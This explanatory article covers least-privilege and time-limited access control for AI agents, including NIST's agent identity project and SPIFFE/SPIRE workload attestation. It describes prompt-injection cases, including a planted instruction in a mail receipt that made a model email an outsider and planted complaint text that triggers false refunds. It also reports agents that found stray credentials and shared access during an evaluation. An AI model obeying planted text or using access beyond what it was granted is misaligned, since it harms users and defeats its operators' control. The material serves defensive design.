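# Least privilege and least persistence in authenticating and authorising AI systems

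## What do least privilege and least persistence mean?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each user or program should hold only the permissions its current job requires. Least persistence is the principle that those permissions, and the keys or tokens that carry them, should exist only while the job is running.

Security engineers developed both ideas for people who log in to shared computers and for programs that call one another. Companies now apply them to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them choose and carry out actions, such as reading a mailbox or changing a database record. An agent needs permission to do these things, and an attacker who hijacks it or steals the key it logs in with gets the same permission. The harm depends largely on how broad that permission is and how long it lasts. Agents are harder to limit in both ways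 because their usefulness depends on their flexibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this flexibility tempts developers to hand over broad sets of tools and credentials at the start.

### Identity, permission and proof

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether they may have what they ask for. At a hotel reception desk, the clerk authenticates a guest by comparing their face with their passport photograph. The clerk then looks up the booking to decide what the guest is authorised to use, which might be room 412 and the pool but not the conference floor. Either step can fail while the other works. The clerk may identify the guest correctly but hand over the key to the wrong room, or may honour a genuine booking for an impostor.

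The guest is a principal, meaning any party that a system can identify and give permissions to. A program or an AI agent can also be a principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the principal the "unit of accountability", meaning that when something goes wrong, the records should lead back to a principal. In that paper, "authorize" means to grant access. The word now also covers the check that a system makes when each request arrives.

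The passport and the room's key card are both credentials, things a principal presents to prove its identity or authority. Only the person in the photograph can use the passport, but anyone who has the key card can open the door, including a thief who finds it. Engineers call a digital credential that works for any holder a bearer token. The card also has a scope, the set of things it permits (access to room 412 and the pool), and a lifetime (until noon on Thursday). Least privilege concerns the scope, and least persistence concerns the lifetime.

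### Least privilege and two companion principles

According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five design principles in a 1974 article, drawing on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system. In 1975, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial with eight principles. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

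They argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents. A program without permission to write to a file cannot ruin the file through a bug. They added that a system with fewer privileged programs has fewer unexpected interactions between them, and that an auditor investigating a misuse has fewer programs to examine. The military rule of "need to know" is an older form of the same idea.

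Current explanations of least privilege give more weight to account theft. IBM's *What is Principle of Least Privilege (PoLP)?* describes an attacker who takes over a marketing analyst's account. If the company has kept the account's permissions narrow, the attacker reaches only a few sales dashboards. Otherwise, the attacker may also reach production databases and file servers from projects that ended months ago. The analyst presumably once needed those project servers, but nobody removed the access when the need ended.

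A narrow set of permissions achieves nothing unless the system enforces it, and two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles deal with enforcement. The first, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, so it needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Checking takes time, so engineers are tempted to check once and remember the result. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted people to examine such shortcuts sceptically, because whenever a principal's authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result. A token that stays valid for a month can be a remembered result of this sort. The issuer checks once, and the token then gives access for thirty days unless the receiving service also looks up whether the permission still stands.

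The other is the principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. The system denies access by default, and the rules list what it permits. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused access and soon reports it. When the rules list what is prohibited instead, an omission may go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

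Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a violation of any of these principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. They did not offer the principles as absolute rules.

### The confused deputy

A program can hold its permissions legitimately, pass every check, and still take an action without a request from anyone entitled to ask for it. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

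Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics about how people used the programming language to (SYSX)STAT, a file in that directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

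Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse every file name outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse every name in SYSX either, because someone with proper access to that directory might make the same request. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and a programmer would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the engineers added the permission. To notice this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

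According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one a given request relied on. Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let a program choose between the two. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and there were kinds of authority other than file access.

Least privilege would have partly prevented the loss. If the engineers had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a user could then have named the statistics file and overwritten it, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, use a version in which the compiler's job includes updating the billing file, so it needs the permission and the attack still works. Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused deputy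 can do, but they don't prevent it from being tricked into misusing the permissions it has.

Hardy's own answer depends on a difference between two ways of recording permissions. With an access control list, each object has a list of the principals who may use it, and the system looks for the requester on the list. With capabilities, each principal holds unforgeable tickets, each of which identifies one object and grants the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the two designs list-oriented and ticket-oriented.

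The attack at Tymshare was possible because the user supplied the name of the file, while the compiler supplied the right to write to it. In the capability design, the compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the file that will receive the debugging output. A user who has no ticket for the billing file therefore can't direct the output there. Hardy had a stake in this conclusion because he worked for Key Logic, which made the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A drawback of capabilities is that it's harder for an owner to find out who can reach a file, because tickets may have been passed on many times and there is no access list to check.

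AI agents have revived the old problem. An agent reads text written by strangers while it holds its user's permissions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text that can change what the agent tries to do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore describes every agent that acts for a chain of other parties as a potential confused deputy.

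### Least persistence and its usual names

The phrase "least persistence" is rare, though the idea is well established under other names. The phrase does not appear to originate in any paper or standard. *Least & Necessary*, Blockchain Commons' catalogue of similarly named principles, has entries for least privilege, least authority and least access, but none for persistence.

Having a separate name for least persistence keeps the question of time from getting lost, since most people think of least privilege as a matter of scope, as Badman and Kosinski (2026) observe in *What is just-in-time access?*. Least privilege arguably covers least persistence already. A finished job needs no privileges, so a strict reading of the 1975 wording would remove them all at the end, and IBM includes time in its definition. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised the difficulty of timing when an owner withdraws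 access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. None of their eight principles settles which to do.

Standing privilege, a permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it, is probably the most useful of the established terms. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* traces the problem to lists and groups that somebody must update by hand whenever a person changes jobs or leaves. Because the updates lag, people accumulate permissions that their current work does not need, which is called privilege creep.

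Zero standing privilege means having no such permissions. Bradbury's *The Case for Zero Standing Privileges* treats it as an ideal and recommends "near zero" as the working goal, because an organisation needs at least one emergency account in case its administrators cannot use their own. Bradbury is chief security officer at Okta, which sells software for this purpose, but he cites Microsoft research that found that applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, use less than 10% of the permissions they hold.

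Just-in-time access is the usual way to achieve least persistence. The system issues a permission when a task needs it and removes it when the task ends, often after a second person has approved the request. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, pairs it with "just-enough access", which restricts a user to the exact permissions for the task. The two correspond closely to least persistence and least privilege.

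According to Delinea's vendor guide *What is zero standing privilege?*, credentials that exist only for a session also help to enforce zero standing privilege. They do not guarantee it, because a program may be allowed to request a fresh ten-minute token at any time. Each token soon expires, but the program's permission never lapses, and an attacker who controls the program can keep requesting tokens. Least persistence therefore has to cover the permission as well as the credential. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends time limits on entitlements in general, including role activations and approvals as well as tokens.

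### Where zero trust fits

Both principles are now usually presented as part of zero trust, a broader approach to security that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out in Special Publication 800-207. Older corporate networks treated anything already inside them as trustworthy. In the NIST architecture, as Tallam summarises it, a request's location on the network gives it no trust, and the system checks every access against policy. This is close to complete mediation across a whole organisation.

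Least privilege limits what a successful request can obtain. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* gives the example of a database administrator who can manage databases but cannot view the customer data in them. Zero trust also checks the circumstances of a request, so an administrator who connects from a new place or at an odd hour has to authenticate again. *Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2025), a review that counts least privilege among the core principles of zero trust, criticises traditional role-based permissions because they stay fixed until an administrator changes them by hand.

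### Two stolen credentials

A system can satisfy either principle while violating the other. A bearer token that can read only one folder but never expires limits privilege but not persistence. An administrator's bearer token that expires after ten minutes does the opposite.

A thief with the folder key can read the folder now and a year from now, including every file that staff add in the meantime. The thief cannot change or delete anything, or open other folders. Reading the files breaks nothing, so the owner has little reason to look for a thief. IBM reports that breaches that begin with stolen credentials take about 246 days to find and contain, and a key without an expiry date could work throughout that time.

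A thief with the administrator's token can reach everything for ten minutes. Ten minutes is short for a person working by hand, but a script could copy or delete a lot in that time. Administrators can usually also create accounts and issue keys, so the thief could create a new administrator account in the first minute and keep access after the token expires. The folder key gives a thief no similar way to gain more access, unless somebody has left a password in the folder.

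So the folder key satisfies least privilege but violates least persistence, and the administrator's token does the opposite. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025), a paper on automated software builds, argues that a leaked token is of severely limited use if it lasts only minutes. That is fair for the paper's tokens, which also grant narrow access, but not for the administrator's token, which grants broad access.

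*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the two kinds of excess separately. At each step t of a task, let Aₜ be the set of permissions available to the agent and Pₜ the set that the step needs. The total excess is the sum of |Aₜ − Pₜ| over all steps, which counts every unneeded permission once for each step at which it is available. The paper's worked example is a task with three steps: read a file, configure a service and send a message.

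| Policy | Reach at step 1 | Reach at step 2 | Reach at step 3 | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the task's permissions from start to finish | read, configure, send | read, configure, send | read, configure, send | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Each permission from first need, with no removal | read | read, configure | read, configure, send | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Each permission for its own step only | read | configure | send | 0 |

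The first policy would pass many reviews of least privilege, since every permission on the list is one that the task requires.

Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 simulated workflows in file storage, communication and cloud operations. An agent with every permission in its domain had a mean excess of 117.33. Limiting the agent to exactly the permissions the task required reduced this to 26. But permissions kept after their last use accounted for 13 in both cases, so the much narrower scope did not reduce persistence. These sizes reflect how the researchers built the workflows. The step-by-step policy scored zero, but it relied on advance knowledge of what each step would need, which no real system has. The replay shows that excess scope and excess persistence can change separately, but it gives little evidence of how large either is in practice.

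Yu and colleagues tested a live model, the small language model Qwen2 7B, on a mail task in which it had to read, draft, send and archive. After the approved message had gone out, the delivery receipt contained a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send remained active after it was used, including three where the agent's permissions matched the task exactly. It went out in none of the three runs where the permission expired with the sending step. The test covered only one workflow and one model.

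The planted instruction also arrived after the agent no longer needed to send. If it had arrived while the agent still did, the permission would not have expired in time. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes the general point in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a short life limits how long a leaked credential stays useful but does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

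## Can access control built for people and services be extended to AI agents?

Most companies' access control is built for people, who log in, and services (programs that other programs call over a network), which present keys or certificates. An AI agent is a program, so a company could treat it as a service. But an agent also takes instructions in plain language and decides how to carry them out, as an employee does. Specialists disagree about whether existing systems can handle that combination.

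### The parts that need an identity

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. At least six parts of the system need an identity.

| Part | Its work in the shop | Why it needs an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | The network address where the language model receives text and returns its output | The shop must know that it is sending customers' messages to the real service |
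| Agent software | Sends each complaint to the model and carries out the actions the model proposes | Every other part must decide what this program may do |
| Tool server | Offers actions such as "look up order" and "issue refund" | The payment system must know who is asking it to pay out money |
| Data store | Holds orders and addresses | An impostor could feed the agent invented orders |
| Pipeline job | Adds the day's complaints to a searchable archive each night | It can read every complaint, though nobody is logged in while it runs |
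| Sub-agent | A second agent that the first one starts, perhaps to read a long warranty | The records should show which agent acted and which agent started it |

The model only returns text. The agent software turns that text into a request to the tool server or the data store and signs it with the software's own credential. Authentication can therefore confirm that the request came from the shop's genuine agent, but not where the idea for it came from.

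### What agents change

A developer can read the code of an ordinary service and list nearly everything it will ever need to reach. An agent receives a goal and chooses its steps while it runs, so no such list exists in advance, and administrators tend to grant too much access. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a submission to NIST from a small organisation, draws this contrast between agents and microservices, the small single-purpose programs that make up many modern applications.

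Agents can also be short-lived and numerous. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that a digital identity risk group at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, found that an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, has no fixed location, and can multiply by being copied. No standard process exists for issuing credentials to new agents. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that one agent may act for several principals in one task and hand work to sub-agents. The shop's agent might read Ana's complaint and then Ben's, and it needs different permissions for each.

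These last differences are mostly a matter of degree. Cloud platforms have long run programs that last only seconds, and an ordinary web server acts for thousands of customers. Engineers already know how to give a short-lived program a short-lived certificate and attach a customer's name to a request.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into the old systems. Engineers have long known of attacks that cause untrusted data to run as a command, and in databases they can largely prevent them by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody has a reliable way to keep the two apart, so anything an agent reads may change what it tries to do next. AWS also notes on its security blog that agents may miss an unstated limit that a person would recognise, and can complete an unintended action before anyone can intervene.

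### Five practices that NIST criticised

NIST criticised five common ways of deploying agents in its blog post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026). The agency had learned of them from public comments and talks with people in the field. Its general complaint is that they repeat mistakes identity specialists have spent decades trying to get rid of.

People often give an agent their own password or login. The mail service or bank then records the agent's actions as the user's, and nobody can later tell which of them acted. NIST considers this especially serious in finance and health care, which depend on non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot later deny a transaction. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Atsign, which sells such a system, commented on NIST's post that logs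 should record that Alice's agent acted on her authority, not that Alice acted herself.

A borrowed login also violates least privilege, because the agent can reach everything its owner can. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker rules out the practice for both reasons. He would give every agent its own identity and, when it works for one person, attach that person's identity to each request.

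A company can impose this rule on its own agents but not on those its customers bring. If a customer has shared a password with a shopping agent, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on agent credentials linked to a user, but NIST says the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

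Developers also give agents static API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends with each request. A static key is a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it, and it often gives access to everything the service offers, although some providers issue restricted keys. NIST notes that developers leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents carry them across many networks and tools, any of which could leak them. A key may also keep working for years after an agent that needed it for five minutes has finished. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that only one service will accept, and sender-constrained tokens, which require the user of the token to hold a matching private key. It argues that companies can build these with existing standards.

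Excessively broad access remains common even at companies that have replaced their old keys, because an administrator can just as easily give a modern token a broad role. Agents make the consequences worse because they try many routes to a goal and may use whatever access they find, whereas a person with unnecessary access to a database may never open it. NIST says the result could be the deletion of whole datasets or codebases.

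Tight permissions for the agent do not fully solve this, since an agent may find forgotten credentials that belong to somebody else and use them to gain more access. Biometric Update reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, they found working credentials and shared access information with one another. A company that wants to limit its agents therefore has to clean up old credentials across the whole organisation, including those never meant for agents.

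Many developers run an agent on their own computer under their own user account. The operating system gives the agent the same access as the developer and records its commands under the developer's name. This combines the problems of a shared login with those of an overly broad scope. The agent often also reads static keys from local files. The company loses track of how many agents it has, because no central register lists them. NIST accepts that people will keep running agents locally. It suggests placing them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent can run commands but has little access to anything outside, or in a hardened harness, the software around the model that controls what it can do.

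The last of the five practices is relying too heavily on a person to approve what the agent does. Users who are constantly asked for permission learn to click "allow" without reading, so their approval proves very little about what they wanted. NIST compares this with attackers who send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. The questions themselves can also be dangerous. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used protocol through which agents reach tools and data, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information. If a tool asks for a password and the user types it in, the agent can again impersonate the user. The protocol's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information.

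NIST gives no figures on how common the five practices are or how much harm each has done, so the post is better evidence of what identity specialists worry about than of how often agents fail in these ways.

### From a concept paper to ten tenets

The post belongs to a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working demonstrations of security technology. The project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposed to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. In it, NCCoE also asked for help with basic questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents and how systems built from agents differ from systems built from microservices.

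Almost all the standards under consideration came from existing practice. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* names OAuth, which lets one application act for a user in another without having the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs an identity. The main exception was MCP, which developers created for AI systems. NIST also intended to draw on its own guidance on zero trust and on protecting tokens from theft.

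The project's proposed scope was narrower than the title suggests, leaving out systems that only generate text or look up documents before answering, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. The shop in the earlier example would be in scope once its agent could issue refunds. The project also excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, although Hogan Lovells notes that later stages may include them. NIST could reasonably begin with agents that a company controls, but this postponed the problem of handling untrusted agents, which is one of the hardest.

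Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told a conference that about 650 responses had arrived by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He said the NCCoE asked for so much advice because standards are normally much more mature when it begins this kind of work. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* also reports that he described respondents as mainly divided between a larger group that wants standards to evolve and a smaller one that wants a revolution.

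The published responses differ on more than the speed of change. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, wanted any discussion of agent security to start with identity, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. SpruceID, a vendor of digital credentials, preferred signed credentials carried by the agent over permissions kept separately by each resource. This matches the choice between tickets and lists that Saltzer and Schroeder described. The Box Commons asked NIST to treat an agent's safety record as part of its identity, so that an agent without a certificate of safe behaviour could not work in sensitive settings.

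On 27 October 2026, NIST followed with ten principles, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they require in combination:

- Each agent has an identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and the records connect it to whoever launched it.
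- Its access is minimal and temporary, and the organisation can withdraw it.
- People take part in decisions when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what the agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A log that the agent cannot alter records its actions, and anyone who tampers with the log leaves signs of it.

Least privilege and least persistence are thus both requirements on the same access. The demand for human involvement is consistent with the August post, because NIST objected there to constant approvals, and the tenets require human involvement only for the decisions with the most at stake.

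NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the tenets at once. Suppose a customer named Carl sends the shop a complaint containing planted text that tells the agent to refund Ben's order to Carl's card. With delegation, the agent's request identifies Carl as the customer it is acting for, so the payment system can refuse to refund Ben's order. Least privilege can prevent refunds to any card except the one that paid. Policy separation puts these rules outside the model, where Carl's text cannot change them. With deterministic decisions, the same request gets the same answer every time, whereas a second language model acting as judge might be misled by the same text as the first.

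However, Carl has an easier attack. He can plant text that gets the agent to refund his own order to his own card for a fault that never existed. The request contains the right customer, order and card, so every check succeeds and the shop loses the money.

According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The NCCoE plans to test them in demonstrations for companies and for consumers. It will then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, with example designs and build details from laboratory work on commercially available products. Until then, the tenets describe what a good system should do, with little evidence of how well anyone can build one. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term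 that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

### Extend the old systems or replace them?

NIST holds that future protocols for agents should build on today's identity standards. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry group's guide, also works within identity and access management, and calls its core principles "agentic identity imperatives". AWS likewise favours extending existing security frameworks with additions for agents.

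Several critics commented on NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". In a response titled "Identity Is Not Authority", David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies proposed that before each action with serious consequences, the system should check that somebody has recognised authority for that action, and refuse if it finds none. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, worries about agents that can show a valid login when nobody has verified what the user wanted them to do.

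Carl's false complaint shows that the critics are right about the limit, but the limit may not call for a new system. Companies face the same problem with employees, since an accountant authorised to pay invoices can pay a false one. They respond with spending limits and audits, and don't treat the false payment as a failure of the accountant's login.

Permissions can also be made more specific. Instead of being allowed to issue refunds in general, an agent could be allowed to refund up to £50 on order 4471 to the card that paid for it. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can express limits this detailed. The agent will always have some discretion, because no permission can establish whether the item was really broken.

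The Box Commons proposes filling this gap with certificates of safe behaviour. A certificate might help a shop choose between two agents, but it is based on how an agent behaved in past tests, and an attacker will look for a text that the testers never tried. Certification could therefore supplement access control, but it could not replace it as a way to limit what a misled agent can reach.

Another commenter under the NIST post worried about what happens between checks. An agent may receive permission at the start of a task and then switch tools, call another agent or find a different data source. Each permission along the way can be valid even if the work as a whole no longer matches what the user asked for. Complete mediation partly addresses this, since a check at each step detects a change of tools. But the component doing the checks also needs information about the original task. NIST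 mentions work on transaction tokens, which carry this information along the chain of requests, so supporters of complete mediation have an answer, though it is incomplete.

A different objection comes from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, which argues that each organisation added to a transaction increases what all the others have to take on trust. Suppose that a travel agency's agent books a room through a hotel's agent, which passes the payment to a third company's agent. The hotel can verify the travel agency's token, but the token is only as trustworthy as the agency's administrators, the machines that store its keys and the system that sets its policies, none of which the hotel can inspect. The payment company takes on all these risks as well as the hotel's own. Hushmesh argues that only a new foundation, in which cryptography makes these dependencies checkable, will solve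 the problem.

This is a stronger case for something new, and part of it fell outside NIST's project, which excluded agents from untrusted sources. Companies already accept inherited trust of this kind when they let a partner's staff log in with the partner's own accounts, but they rely on contracts and choose their partners slowly. Agents that find and hire one another while they run would leave no time for either. Hushmesh's comment identifies a real gap, but it contains no test or measurement to show that Hushmesh's own design would close it.

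The Kantara group's experience is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. According to Biometric Update, Fiske's team set out to extend its framework for digital identity risks to agents and concluded that agents needed a separate one. But such a framework is a list of risks, and a company could adopt a new list while still handling most of the risks on it through existing protocols. Two of the team's listed risks are identities left behind after an agent is retired and unused credentials that an attacker can exploit. Administrators have dealt with both in ordinary service accounts for years.

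Aegis Labs (2026), a small publisher of specifications, told NIST that agents are a third class of principal, distinct from people and service accounts, and need their own authorisation model. This may be mostly a dispute about labels, because NIST also wants each agent to have a separate identity, with its own permissions and a link to whoever is responsible for it. NIST expects existing standards to change to support this.

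Within a single organisation, the evidence so far favours extending existing access controls to AI agents. All five practices that NIST criticised are failures to use those controls, and a new architecture would not stop a developer from leaving a key in a log file. The case for replacing them is stronger where agents from different organisations interact, but nobody in this debate has yet produced a test comparing the two approaches.

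### Does a permission belong to the agent or to the task?

NIST also asked in its concept paper whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a specific task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. An agent that keeps one identity for a year is as prone to privilege creep as an employee. If the identity ends with the task, its permissions end too, but investigation becomes harder because the records may name an agent that existed for forty seconds and contain nothing about the thousand similar agents that ran that day.

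The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because an agent's identity and its permissions need not last equally long. A system can limit an agent to permissions that the company has approved for it, that the person it is working for also has, and that the current task needs. Thakker's rule in Help Net Security, that an agent working for one person may do only what both are allowed to do, covers the first two conditions.

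Thakker gives the example of an agent that helps engineers change a company's infrastructure. He would let the agent propose a change and test the plan, but not apply it. Applying it requires the same review as a change by a person. If the engineer may alter network and database settings and today's task concerns the network, the agent can propose and test network changes and nothing else. Tomorrow it may work on a database under the same identity, with a different T. The company keeps A on file throughout, but A is not a standing privilege if the agent cannot use it without a task.

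Some agents have no such boundary. Thakker's other example sorts support tickets all day for the whole business. It serves no particular person, so U does not apply. He would let it read the queue and change only labels and routing, which satisfies least privilege. But its task never ends, so the permission stays in force indefinitely. The company could treat each ticket as a separate task and issue a new permission for each, but it would then have to authorise the agent every few seconds. The case for a lasting permission depends on how little harm someone could do with that access. The harm may be considerable if customers put passwords or medical details in their tickets.

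A lasting identity has another weakness, which Fiske's group calls identity drift. A company may replace the model inside an agent with a more capable one while keeping the agent's name and permissions. The administrators approved A based on what they expected the old model to do with it. Unless a change of model triggers a new review of A, even a system that calculates A ∩ U ∩ T correctly for every request would still rely on that outdated judgement.

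## How does an AI component prove what it is?

When the shop's payment system receives a request for a £20 refund, it has to establish which program sent the request. If the request includes an API key, the system looks up the key in a table, finds the shop's account and accepts the request. This establishes that the sender has the key, but the sender could be the refund agent, another of the shop's programs that uses the same key, or a thief who found the key in a log file.

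*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern for agent identity", partly for this reason. Engineers at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies wrote it as a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts static keys for older or low-risk agents if the keys grant narrow access and the company replaces them often, but it wants companies to phase them out.

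The alternatives use key pairs. A program signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, so the program can prove that it has the private key without sending it to anyone. But this too only proves possession. To establish an identity, somebody has to check which program has the private key and then issue a signed document, such as a certificate, that links the public key to a name.

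### How SPIRE identifies a running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for naming programs and giving them identity documents, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Engineers call a running program a workload, and its identity a workload identity. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, which usually covers one organisation, and a path within it. The refund agent might have the trust domain shop.example and the path /support/refund-agent.

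SPIRE has a central server that signs identity documents and a local program on each machine that hands them out. (SPIRE calls the local program an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) An administrator first registers the conditions a program must meet to receive a name. The refund agent might have to run on a machine tagged "support", under the user account "refunds" and from a particular file. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next on a machine rented from AWS:

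1. The local program gets an identity document for the machine from AWS and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server checks the document with AWS and looks up other facts, such as the machine's tags. It then issues a certificate to the local program.
3. The server sends the local program the registrations that apply to this machine and signs a certificate for each one. The local program stores them.
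4. The refund agent starts and asks the local program for its identity through a channel inside the machine.
5. The operating system reports which process made the call, and the local program looks up that process's user account and file.
6. If the details match a registration, the local program gives the refund agent the certificate for that name.

Attestation means providing checkable evidence about what code is running and on which machine. The first two steps attest the machine, and the last three attest the process.

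Because the server sends each machine only the registrations that apply to it, an attacker who takes over one machine cannot collect every identity in the company. But an attacker who controls that machine's operating system can make any program on it look like the refund agent. If the only condition the administrator registers for an identity is a user account, every program running under that account qualifies. A coding agent running under a developer's account could then obtain an identity meant for the developer's other software.

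A fault in the machine check undermines every later step. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.6*, the SPIRE server verified the signature on one part of the evidence from AWS but read the machine's identity from another part, which an attacker could alter. Anyone who controlled one machine on Amazon's EC2 service could therefore impersonate any other during attestation. Version 1.14.6 fixed the fault.

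SPIFFE defines three types of identity document. An X.509 certificate is the type that secure websites use, and a program presents it when it opens a connection. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a short signed text that a program sends with a request. The newest, the WIT (Workload Identity Token), is a JWT that also contains the program's public key. The default lifetimes below come from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and the WIT's range comes from SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification.

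| Identity document | What the program must do to use it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | Prove that it has the private key when it opens the connection | 1 hour by default |
| JWT | Send it, since this is a bearer token | 5 minutes by default |
| WIT | Send it with a separate proof signed with the private key | Typically minutes to hours |

The JWT has the shortest life because its sender doesn't have to prove that it holds a private key. A service that receives a JWT can forward it to another service and appear to be the original sender. To limit this, the JWT includes the name of its intended recipient, and other services should reject it.

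SPIRE automatically replaces each document before it expires. The server's signing keys last 24 hours by default. Kasselman and colleagues also treat renewal as a security check, because the system can examine the machine and software again and refuse a new credential if something is wrong.

Several running copies of a program can share one identity document. The WIT specification allows SPIRE to give the same token to several copies on one machine. If ten copies of the refund agent share a token, an investigator needs other records to tell which one made a payment. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate identity for each running copy, but it also describes a pattern in which collaborating agents share one.

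### Where the first credential comes from

A program could fetch its credentials from a secure store, but it would first need a credential to authenticate itself to the store. This is the bootstrap problem. If a developer solves it by putting a password in the program's configuration file, the program again depends on a static secret. In its roadmap, SPIFFE (2026) calls the first credential "the bottom turtle", after the old joke that the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

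SPIRE solves the problem by using information that other systems already have. AWS has a record of which machines it is running, and the operating system can identify the calling process. The refund agent therefore needs no secret to request its identity.

The starting evidence can be weak because it gives no authority to act. Programs on the machine can usually fetch the AWS document, which identifies only the machine. A thief who copied it might be able to impersonate the machine to the SPIRE server, but could not use it to issue a refund. The certificate that the refund agent later receives also contains a name but no permissions, and the payment system decides separately what a program with that name may do.

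An administrator still has to give the local program the SPIRE server's public certificates in advance, so that the program can check that it is talking to the genuine server. The certificates are not secret, but an attacker who replaced them could direct the program to a false server.

Some machines have no cloud platform to identify them. For these, the SPIRE server can create a join token, a secret that an administrator copies to the new machine. The token is meant to work only once and expires after 600 seconds by default, which makes it much less dangerous than a permanent password. SPIRE version 1.14.6 fixed a second fault that let several machines join with the same token if they presented it at the same moment.

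SPIRE has a larger gap on machines a company does not control. The SPIFFE project says its standard does not yet cover managed AI agent platforms, build services such as GitHub Actions, or cloud functions whose servers the customer cannot configure. The customer has nowhere to install the local program on these services. The project plans an interface that programs could call remotely, but only for platforms that already provide a starting credential.

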